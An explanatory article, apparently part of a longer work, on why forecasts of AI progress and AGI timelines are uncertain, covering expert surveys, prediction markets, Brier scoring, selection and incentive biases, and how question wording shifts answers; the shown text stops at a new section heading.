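# Why AI forecasts are often speculative: expert bias, measurable proxies and unforeseen breakthroughs

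## What an AI forecast is made of

AI forecasts estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects. Some are modest, such as predictions of next year's best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems). Others give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around these dates, which range from the next couple of years to the second half of the century.

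An AI forecast has four parts: a target, some evidence, a rule for getting from the evidence to the target, and a stated uncertainty. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The target is for AI to complete most text-based tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" by 2030. The evidence is more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI output on text-based work tasks. Models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The rule is that recent trends persist. The uncertainty is a range of 88% to 97% success, which assumes that those trends do continue.

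The choice of rule changes the forecast a great deal. A rise of ten percentage points in five quarters is eight points a year, and a straight line at that pace passes 100% in the middle of 2029, which is impossible. If the odds of success (1.5 to 1 at the start, about 2.3 to 1 five quarters later) instead keep growing by the same factor each year, the success rate reaches about 92% at the start of 2030. This is rough arithmetic on two rounded figures, not the paper's own model, but both methods fit those two points equally well, so the data can't determine which is right.

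Critics object to each ingredient. They argue that the experts who supply judgements are a selected group, often with a career or financial stake in the answer, and that measurements of progress cover what is easy to score, which may not be what matters. They also argue that breakthroughs come without warning, so a rule that extrapolates from the past will miss them. A forecast with all three faults can be either too early or too late.

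### Four methods

For the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The team fitted a smooth curve through each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crosses 50%. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, that year was 2047. In the newest round, answered in December 2024, it is 2042, according to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). These dates are not the median expert's, although people often call them that. If one respondent gives 90% by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average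 is 50%, though neither regards 2040 as an even bet. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research but are not known to have unusual skill at forecasting.

Crowd platforms and prediction markets, such as Metaculus and Manifold, pool the probabilities of anyone who takes part and reward accuracy through a scoring rule or a market price. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, reports that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The platforms react to news faster than occasional surveys, and Metaculus has a good record on short, well-specified questions. They are less suited to distant questions because a bettor has little reason to tie up money for decades. A platform must also define AGI by criteria a referee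 can check, and this narrower definition is usually easier to meet, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

Compute-based models start from processing power, or compute. The modeller picks an anchor, typically an estimate of the human brain's computational capacity, then projects how much compute developers will be able to use as chips get cheaper, budgets grow and training methods improve. The forecast date is when the projection reaches the anchor. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), the most influential model of this type, gave a median date around 2050; Sarma and colleagues cite later analyses that use newer trend data and give dates around 2030. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This method makes assumptions explicit, but estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and the models also assume that brain-level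 compute would lead to general intelligence.

Trend extrapolation, the method Mertens and colleagues use, extends a measured series without relying on theory. The best-known series is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and its growth may have sped up since. Extrapolation has the advantage of being based on observations, but it cannot predict when a trend will plateau or jump.

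Sarma and colleagues treat the shift toward earlier dates across several methods as a meaningful signal. They also note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors, so agreement among four methods should count for less than it would if the methods were independent.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

Forecasters often seem to disagree because they are predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (perhaps only inside the company that built the system), when people have built it into widely used products and workflows, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security.

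A computer scientist who forecasts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who forecasts "no large labour effect until 2045" can both be right. A system that meets the computer scientist's definition of AGI could exist in a laboratory in 2030, and firms, regulators and workers could then take fifteen years to reorganise around it. The two forecasters really disagree only if they expect different delays. Fifteen years would be quick compared with the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades. Software might take far less time, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and a sufficiently capable system could help with its own roll-out.

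Some forecasts separately estimate the delay between AI being able to do office work and actually doing it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. It then gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that. Medians don't add exactly, but together these suggest a date around 2044, so the same forecast combines a fairly early date for AGI with a fairly late one for the takeover of office work.

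Even specialists misdescribe survey questions. Sarma and colleagues describe the "full automation of labour" (FAOL) question in the expert surveys as one that requires economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues asked researchers when every occupation *could* be fully automated and instructed them to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did the primary drafting of their review under human direction and checking. Labels can also change meaning between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which HLMI meant machines that beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a much lower bar than every task.

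Forecasters can disagree even when they are predicting the same outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%.

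### How to score a forecast

Words like "probable" make poor forecasts because people interpret them differently. Hickman recounts in *How Not To Predict The Future* that in the 1960s the CIA's Sherman Kent asked 23 NATO analysts to turn phrases from intelligence reports into numbers, and "probable" meant a 30% chance to one analyst and 80% to another. A number helps only if everyone also knows what would make the forecast true. The written rules that decide this are called the question's resolution criteria.

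Defining the terms of an AI forecast is hard. Sempere reports in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that a colleague knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI". Even the number of hardware operations a dollar buys depends on their numerical precision and on whether a multiply-and-add counts as one or two. Researchers may also disagree when they are given the same definition. Cybernews gave 103 researchers a definition of AGI in a small online poll in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% thought it could never be built, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

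The criteria also determine what a percentage means. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of a long-running expert panel, first presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid progress" scenario. The institute had actually asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched events, and it corrected the text after a reader's critique. A forecaster could answer 23% to that question while being certain that most of the panel won't choose "rapid".

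Once a question has resolved, the usual grade is the Brier score. Write *p* for the stated probability and count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

(*p* − outcome)²

and lower is better. A 10% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81; if the event fails to happen, the same forecast scores 0.01. A coin-flip forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. In the original version, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts, the errors on "rain" and "no rain" both count, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and every figure is double.

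Because the error is squared, forecasters get the lowest, and so best, average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 30% chance, then over many such cases a forecaster who says 30% averages 0.21, one who says 50% averages 0.25, and one who says 0% averages 0.30.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't show skill. In Brier's example, rain fell on three of ten occasions. Someone with no skill who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on the single scale. The actual forecaster, who could partly tell the wet occasions from the dry ones, scored a better 0.095.

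That unskilled 30% is a base rate, the frequency of an event in a class of similar past cases. A sensible forecaster starts with the base rate, but choosing the class is difficult. For a new company, Sempere suggests looking at the success rates of start-ups, of all new businesses, and of start-ups founded by one's friends, which will presumably differ. There are no past cases of machines that can do every human job, so choosing a substitute class, such as earlier general-purpose technologies, is a matter of judgement.

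Scores also take a long time to reveal a bad forecaster of rare events. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until it happens, someone who always says 0% scores better than someone who correctly says 2%. If it happens in year 50, the correct forecaster is ahead by only 0.02, with a total score of 0.98 against 1.00 (lower is better).

### Four senses of "speculative"

People who call an AI forecast speculative may mean that nobody has seen a comparable case resolved. This is true of AGI, which is why Sarma and colleagues rate specific AGI dates as weak evidence. But some other AI forecasts have been checked against results. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median one-year forecast was mostly on target for benchmarks related to AI research. It is unknown whether that skill extends to fifteen-year forecasts. Sempere quotes the psychologist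 Philip Tetlock's 2015 view that there is no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years ahead beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. Sempere then points to a later study in which experts predicting slow-moving political variables over 25 years scored 0.07. A forecaster could get the same good score by quoting the base rate for events that happen about one time in thirteen.

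The complaint may instead be that the forecast measures a proxy for the thing of interest. Success on text tasks at minimally sufficient quality is a loose proxy for automated work. Sempere draws an analogy with recorded music. Portable players gave listeners something different from a concert hall and never automated it, so a count of automated concert halls would have missed the change. A proxy can therefore understate an effect as well as exaggerate it.

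Forecasts are also fragile, because small changes in their assumptions can change the answer. Hickman, an experienced forecaster, estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by breaking the question into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Using six steps from a report by Joe Carlsmith, she assigned probabilities of 80%, 95%, 80%, 60%, 55% and 80%, which gave 16.1%. Using a colleague's breakdown into motive, means, opportunity and their coincidence, she got 1.7%. Both breakdowns looked plausible to her. Compute-based models have the same weakness. If available compute grows fourfold a year, raising the anchor a thousandfold delays the forecast date by five years. If growth slows to 1.5-fold, the same change delays it by seventeen. Modellers can at least report this kind of doubt by running the calculation several ways and publishing the range of results.

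Such exercises don't help when the list of possibilities is incomplete. Probability theory describes how to shift belief among hypotheses as evidence comes in, but it assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list. Sempere suspects that with AI it often isn't. His example is the rise of large language models, which observers generally failed to predict, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. He does not conclude that people should give up on probabilities, because alternatives such as scenario planning may assume even more about how events will unfold.

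## Who forecasts AI, and how selection and incentives bias them

The AI forecasts that reach newspapers usually come from people who chose a career in AI, were invited to a survey or panel, decided to answer, and said something a journalist thought worth repeating. Each step excludes some people. If the people excluded hold different views from those who remain, the published forecasts will be biased even when every forecaster is sincere. Money and reputation can add to this bias.

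### Who enters the field and who gets invited

People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to make a career of it. AI Impacts, the research project led by Katja Grace that runs the large researcher surveys, guessed in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that groups selected for optimism would give median dates around two decades earlier than other groups. This was a judgement, not a measurement, and typical forecasts then looked much further ahead. Adding two decades to the newest survey's 2042 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would more than double the wait.

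Insiders may also give early dates because they know more. Someone who works with the technology every day may expect fast progress because they have watched it happen. Readers can't tell from the dates alone how much they reflect optimism and how much they reflect knowledge.

A survey's forecasts also depend on who is invited. AI Impacts writes to every author it can find from six leading publication venues. This rule is transparent, but it leaves out people who don't publish. In the round fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023, as Portfolio reports. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less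 and less at the six venues. If such staff expect earlier dates than academics do, their under-representation makes the survey's date too late. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts describes the round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

Other panels use hand-picked experts. The Forecasting Research Institute built its LEAP panel from the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists top-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Of its 272 experts, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 227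 whose type of employer was recorded, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies. The members of such a panel know a lot about AI risk, but probably few of them think the subject isn't worth studying, since people who think that would have chosen other work.

### Who answers

Suppose 10% of the people invited to a survey answer it, and half of those who answer hold some view, which is 5% of everyone invited. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the 90% who didn't answer hold the view, to 95%, if all of them do.

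This closely matches the December 2024 round. According to Portfolio, 51% of respondents in that round gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Most of the invited researchers didn't respond, so the result can't rule out that only one in twenty of all those invited would give a chance that high.

The extremes need very strange behaviour, though. For the true share to be 5%, every researcher with the view would have to answer, against one in nineteen of the others. More modest differences have modest effects, and there is a simple rule for them. If people with a view are *k* times as likely to answer as people without it, then

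true odds = odds among respondents ÷ *k*

If half of respondents hold the view, the odds among them are 1 to 1. If *k* is 3, the true odds are 1 to 3, so the true share is 25%. If *k* is 1.5, the true share is 40%.

In the comments on AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 survey results, readers argued over how much more likely researchers concerned about AI risk were to respond. The survey had a 15% response rate. One critic thought that unconcerned researchers might not have opened it, and noted that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%. A defender replied that even a threefold difference in response rates would only reduce a reported 40% share of concerned researchers to about 20%, and that a gap that large was implausible because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. The largest differences the team had found, such as those between academia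 and industry or junior and senior authors, were about 1.5-fold. A bias of that size would put the true share between 30% and 50%.

A response rate of 15% isn't unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But low response rates being common doesn't reduce the risk of selection bias.

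Evidence about the people who did not respond is more useful. For the 2023 round, the team looked up demographic details of many non-respondents, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the results. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower participation could not change the totals much. Researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate, and Grace and colleagues found that they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Their underrepresentation therefore makes the survey's date slightly too late. Multiplying the 16% shortfall by the 11-year gap gives a rough estimate of 1.8 years, but the real effect must be smaller because many of the people invited studied elsewhere.

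The team could look up where researchers had studied but not what they thought about AI, so it kept the invitation vague and checked indirectly for opinion-driven refusals. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could have seen only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that the 5% figure did not arise because people alarmed about AI were overrepresented. It is weaker evidence that enthusiasts did not skew the forecast dates, since someone can be excited about AI progress without having thought about its dangers.

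Some people do refuse because of their opinions. In the 2024 round, the team added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did so, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Their worries included that it would help the case for slowing AI down and that long-term risks would draw attention away from systemic problems.

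A better test would vary the payment. In 2023 Grace and colleagues offered $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group answered at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the extra money brought in reluctant researchers and the answers stayed the same, non-response would matter much less. This may be hard to do. A member of the team wrote that an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

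Without such tests, it is difficult to compare surveys. In the December 2024 round, 34% of respondents said that slower global AI progress would make them most optimistic, and another 34% chose faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may well have moved between the two surveys, but they also asked different questions of different people, so the change in the headline figure combines any shift in opinion with the effects of those differences.

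### Whose forecasts get quoted

People who expect human-level AI within ten years have much more reason to write about it than people who expect it in 2090, and journalists have more reason to call them. AI Impacts guessed that these effects make recorded public predictions earlier by less than a decade. It thought AI forecasts are probably not substantially affected by another commonly suspected bias, which is that people predict great technologies will arrive just before their own likely death.

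Company leaders are the most quoted forecasters, and they predict some of the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. It also reports Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.

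In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that leaders of frontier laboratories expected AGI within one to four years, so by about 2030 at the latest. The researcher survey's 2042 date is at least twelve years later. Part of that gap comes from definitions, because "almost all humans at almost all things" is an easier standard than every task. Panels that ask different groups the same questions avoid this problem. Portfolio reports that LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the top laboratories do, while the general public expected less than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

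So the closer people are to the technology, the faster they expect it to move, which fits both hype and inside knowledge.

### Motives on every side

Almost everyone who publishes AI forecasts stands to gain from a particular answer. A company leader raising money benefits if investors believe a huge market is close. One who wants regulation can use an early forecast date to argue that governments must act, perhaps with rules that established companies can meet more easily than new ones. Companies can also have reasons to play down progress. Sarma and colleagues note that laboratories may be reluctant to share measurements of how far AI is automating their own research because they fear competitors, regulators and reputational damage.

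Academics who work on today's AI methods would like them to keep improving, while those whose grants depend on a rival approach would like them to stall. Safety advocates attract attention and donations more easily when the danger looks near. A sceptic who has spent years telling audiences that the technology is a dead end would face public embarrassment for changing their mind.

Many professional forecasters also know each other, which can produce correlated errors. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues thank Ajeya Cotra, who built the best-known compute model; Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step risk argument Hickman used; and Nuño Sempere. Sarma and colleagues also thank Cotra, and both papers thank Daniel Kokotajlo, another prominent AI forecaster. Thanking someone doesn't imply agreement, and Sarma and colleagues also thank Arvind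 Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype.

AI Impacts says the survey team has little reason to bend its results to please funders, because money for this work has been easy to find. It adds that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. This is a fair answer to the suspicion of dishonesty, but it doesn't address the subtler possibility that funders who worry about AI choose to support surveys with questions about those worries.

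Selection and incentives are reasons to check a forecast, but they don't show that it is wrong. To show bias, a critic needs evidence about the forecasts themselves, such as consistent errors in one direction, a gap between what forecasters say in public and in private, or different answers from people with and without a stake.

There is a little evidence about private views. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and resigned in 2026, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that "This is not a marketing stunt". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he also said that executives word their public statements to sound sensible and express more fear in private. If he is right, executives understate their fears in public rather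 than exaggerating them. However, this is one former employee's account, and it is more about danger than timing. Sincere people can also be badly wrong, especially if they joined a company because they already shared its views about AI.

Comparisons between groups are more informative. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, although they made their reputations mostly on questions unrelated to AI and few of them have an AI career to protect.

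Forecasters in the same survey also appear to have underestimated near-term progress. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest task that a model could complete with 80% success took a person about an hour and a half. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, and the model's task length was already close to the December forecasts. A wish to exaggerate AI progress can't explain why all three groups' forecasts were so low. Subtracting a fixed amount for hype from every forecast would therefore make some of them worse, though this doesn't vindicate the company leaders' dates for AGI, which is a much harder target.

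### Independence, disclosure and payment for accuracy

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that the capacity to check influential models be spread across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships. LEAP partly follows this recommendation. Company staff are a minority on its panel, alongside economists, academics and policy experts, and the institute can compare their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. However, an institution independent of AI companies may still depend on philanthropic funders, and a group of universities could share the assumptions of one discipline. Sarma and colleagues therefore also want econometricians, historians of technology and cognitive scientists to take part.

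Disclosure is an easier way to address bias. Grace and colleagues named their funders, registered their analysis plan in advance and released their questions and anonymised data, so outsiders can redo the calculations. But readers can't tell from a disclosure how much to adjust a forecast, and a long list of interests may lead them to dismiss good forecasts along with bad ones.

Paying forecasters for accuracy changes their incentives. AI Impacts offers $50 for taking part, so a careless answer earns as much as a careful one. A forecaster could instead receive, say, $1,000 multiplied by one minus their Brier score. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance would then expect to earn $790 by saying so and $700 by saying 60%. The $90 loss is enough to deter exaggeration by someone with nothing else at stake. It will not deter a chief executive whose next funding round depends on the answer,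 and nobody can pay out on a forecast for the 2040s until decades from now.

Investment in AI is also a rough forecast. Sarma and colleagues count capital spending as evidence because investors lose money if they are wrong. But an investor can also profit by selling to someone more optimistic before the forecast fails, so a high price doesn't always reflect what investors expect.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

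Unlike weather forecasts, AI forecasts can affect what they predict, because the people who build, fund and regulate AI read them. This is called reflexivity, and Sarma and colleagues list it among the problems in checking AI forecasts.

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that came true partly because companies worked to make it true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the expected pace to about two years. Chipmakers came to treat the prediction as a timetable. Each expected its rivals to meet it, so a company that was falling behind spent more to keep up. From the 1990s the industry also published shared roadmaps so that equipment suppliers knew what each generation of chips would need and when. The pace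 still had to be physically possible, and nobody can say how fast chips would have improved if Moore had never published his prediction.

AI forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict. If investors believe that AGI is likely by 2030, they will pay for more chips and researchers, which may bring the date forward. The same belief can delay AGI if it persuades governments to restrict training or companies to pause. The forecaster may not know whether predicting an early date will make that date more or less likely.

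Forecasts are harder to score when people act on them. If someone gives an 80% chance of a serious AI accident within five years, lawmakers respond with strict rules, and no accident happens, the forecast's Brier score is 0.64, much worse than a 50% guess would have scored. Yet the warning may have been correct when it was made, and it was useful because people acted on it. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, which ask how a timeline would change under different policies or levels of investment. The forecaster could then have said 80% without new rules and 10% with them. But once the rules pass, only the 10% forecast can be scored, so the 80% forecast remains untested.

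## How the wording of a question changes the answer

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers two questions about when machines would overtake human workers, and the answers were 69 years apart. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but did not give full automation of labour (FAOL) the same chance until 2116. Portfolio reports that the dates in the December 2024 round were 2042 and 2098, 56 years apart.

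### Every task and every occupation

The two definitions look almost interchangeable. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires unaided machines to do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) requires the same for every occupation. Both questions exclude work in which being human is an advantage, such as jury service.

Full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and some tasks belong to no occupation. A consistent person would therefore give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI by any given year, but the combined answers in all four surveys gave HLMI the higher probability. The gap is much smaller for the earliest dates, with the 2023 survey giving a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027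 and of FAOL by 2037. Respondents were randomly assigned to a question (1,714 for HLMI, 774 for FAOL), so differences between the groups can't explain a gap this large.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possible ones. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so someone who fears a war or an economic collapse might give a later date for FAOL. For this to explain the whole gap, researchers would have to be very pessimistic. Suppose they think full automation by 2116 has an 80% chance if science continues and no chance if it doesn't. Their overall estimate would be 50% only if they put the chance of such a disruption at 37.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The 80% is invented, but any similar figure would also require considerable pessimism.

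Before the FAOL question, respondents also predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may lead them to give later dates. People who read "every task" without such a prompt may picture a typical task and forget how demanding "every" is. If machines have a 90% chance of being able to do each of ten tasks by some year, and the chances are independent, the chance that they can do all ten is only 35%. Real tasks aren't independent, so the true figure would be higher, but still below 90%.

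Respondents may also imagine physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may answer about adoption despite the instruction to think only about feasibility. Their answers about which occupations would be automated last are some evidence against the first explanation, because most respondents apparently weren't thinking of physical work. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into job families, and the most common was computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners had 56 and management had 49.

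Researchers in the survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, which allows a rough cross-check. Extending that progress at a constant rate gives a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far from the 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL). But each researcher described only one area, and the date for "every task" depends on the slowest area.

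### Years or probabilities

The survey team asks every timing question in two formats. Half of the respondents get fixed years and estimate how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half get fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Answers in both formats are points on the same probability curve, so the two formats should give the same result.

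In 2023, respondents who were asked how likely HLMI was by certain years put the 50% point at 2057, while those who were asked when it would reach certain probabilities put it at 2040. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that the years in the question suggest a timescale, so someone who sees "40 years" takes it as a hint about when HLMI might arrive. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate and give them equal weight, so the published date is a compromise between the two.

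Surveying more people doesn't remove the effect of wording. Averaging thousands of answers cancels individual errors that point in different directions, but if a question's format leads most people to give later dates, the average will be later too. The narrow confidence band around the 2023 forecast reflects the number of respondents and doesn't account for the effect of the wording.

### From thousands of answers to one date

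The team has to clean the answers before combining them. In 2023, it removed answers from 196 participants whose probabilities fell over time, such as 40% within ten years and 30% within twenty. These answers are impossible because anything that happens within ten years also happens within twenty. Some people typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023. Others wrote "never", which the team replaced with 100,000,000 years.

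The team fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. The distribution has two adjustable parameters, so its cumulative curve usually can't pass exactly through all three points, and the software finds a close fit. The curve always starts at zero and rises towards 100%, so someone who sees a 20% chance that HLMI will never happen has no way to express this.

The team then averages the curves. Suppose there are only three respondents, who expect the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% after these numbers of years: 3, 10 and 23 for Ada; 10, 30 and 70 for Ben; and 32, 100 and 233 for Cleo. Reading the fitted curves at three points in time gives:

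| Years from now | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 1% | 21% |
| 28 | 95% | 46% | 8% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% | 50% | 82% |

The published date would be 28 years from now. If Cleo became so sceptical that her 50% date moved from 100 years away to 1,000, the combined date would move only to about 32 years, because her curve was already adding little at that point. For the same reason, recording "never" as a hundred million years doesn't distort the combined date. A simple average of the three people's 50% dates would have jumped from 47 years to 347.

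Other ways of combining the curves are just as defensible. In a forum comment about a different set of AGI forecasts, Atkinson fitted gamma curves but combined them using the geometric mean of the odds. This method converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* people together and takes the *n*th root. The results were similar to the original ones. In the example above, this method gives almost the same probability as the simple average at 28 years (52%), but only 10% at ten years, compared with 21%. The simple average is higher at ten years because one person who is confident of an early date can raise it considerably. The 2023 survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 is therefore probably more sensitive to the method than its 50% date.

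Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the combining involve judgement calls. His summary of the data pools the task and occupation questions and describes the median expert. According to the summary attached to *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about his reanalysis, this expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Readers who saw only the HLMI result would have thought it had a 50% chance by 2047. Pooling makes sense if both questions describe the same event, since the disagreement between them then becomes part of the stated uncertainty, but it doesn't show which set of answers is more accurate.

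### Very small probabilities

Wording can have a much larger effect on estimates of rare risks. In discussing their survey's limitations, Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. According to AI Impacts, the people who gave the lower estimates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Because the examples and the answer format changed together, this comparison can't separate their effects.

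The result raises the possibility that researchers who say 5% mean something far smaller, because people asked for a percentage tend to think in whole numbers. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be a tiny number rounded up. This reply answers the worry about rounding well, but it is weaker against the possibility that examples change what people believe. On that point, AI Impacts notes that it knows of only one study with this result, that the lower answers may not be more reliable, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

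The researcher survey also has a smaller inconsistency. In 2023, one random group gave an average chance of 16.2% that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A second group, asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", gave 19.4%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome, so the second estimate should be no higher than the first. The 2022 answers had the same pattern. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely.

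### A share reported as a probability

Researchers can also misreport the question they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to predict how the panel itself would vote on which scenario had come true by 2030, because it is hard to write a rule that decides this for loosely described scenarios. The predicted share of votes for "rapid" progress was 23%, which the institute presented as a probability.

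An expert who answers 23% may be sure that "rapid" will lose the vote, or may think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Reading the answer as the probability of winning can also understate an expert's confidence. An expert who is sure that three scenarios will get 40%, 30% and 30% of the votes would answer 40% for the first, despite being certain that it will win. Even the winning scenario is only the closest match, so some of the developments it describes may not have happened.

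The institute corrected the wording after a critic who writes as titotal objected, but the original version still circulates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a blog post on the panel's results, repeats the "23% chance" as evidence that experts expect less progress than the leaders of AI companies. Other answers from the panel may support that conclusion, but this figure doesn't measure how much progress experts expect.

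### Whether AGI is one threshold

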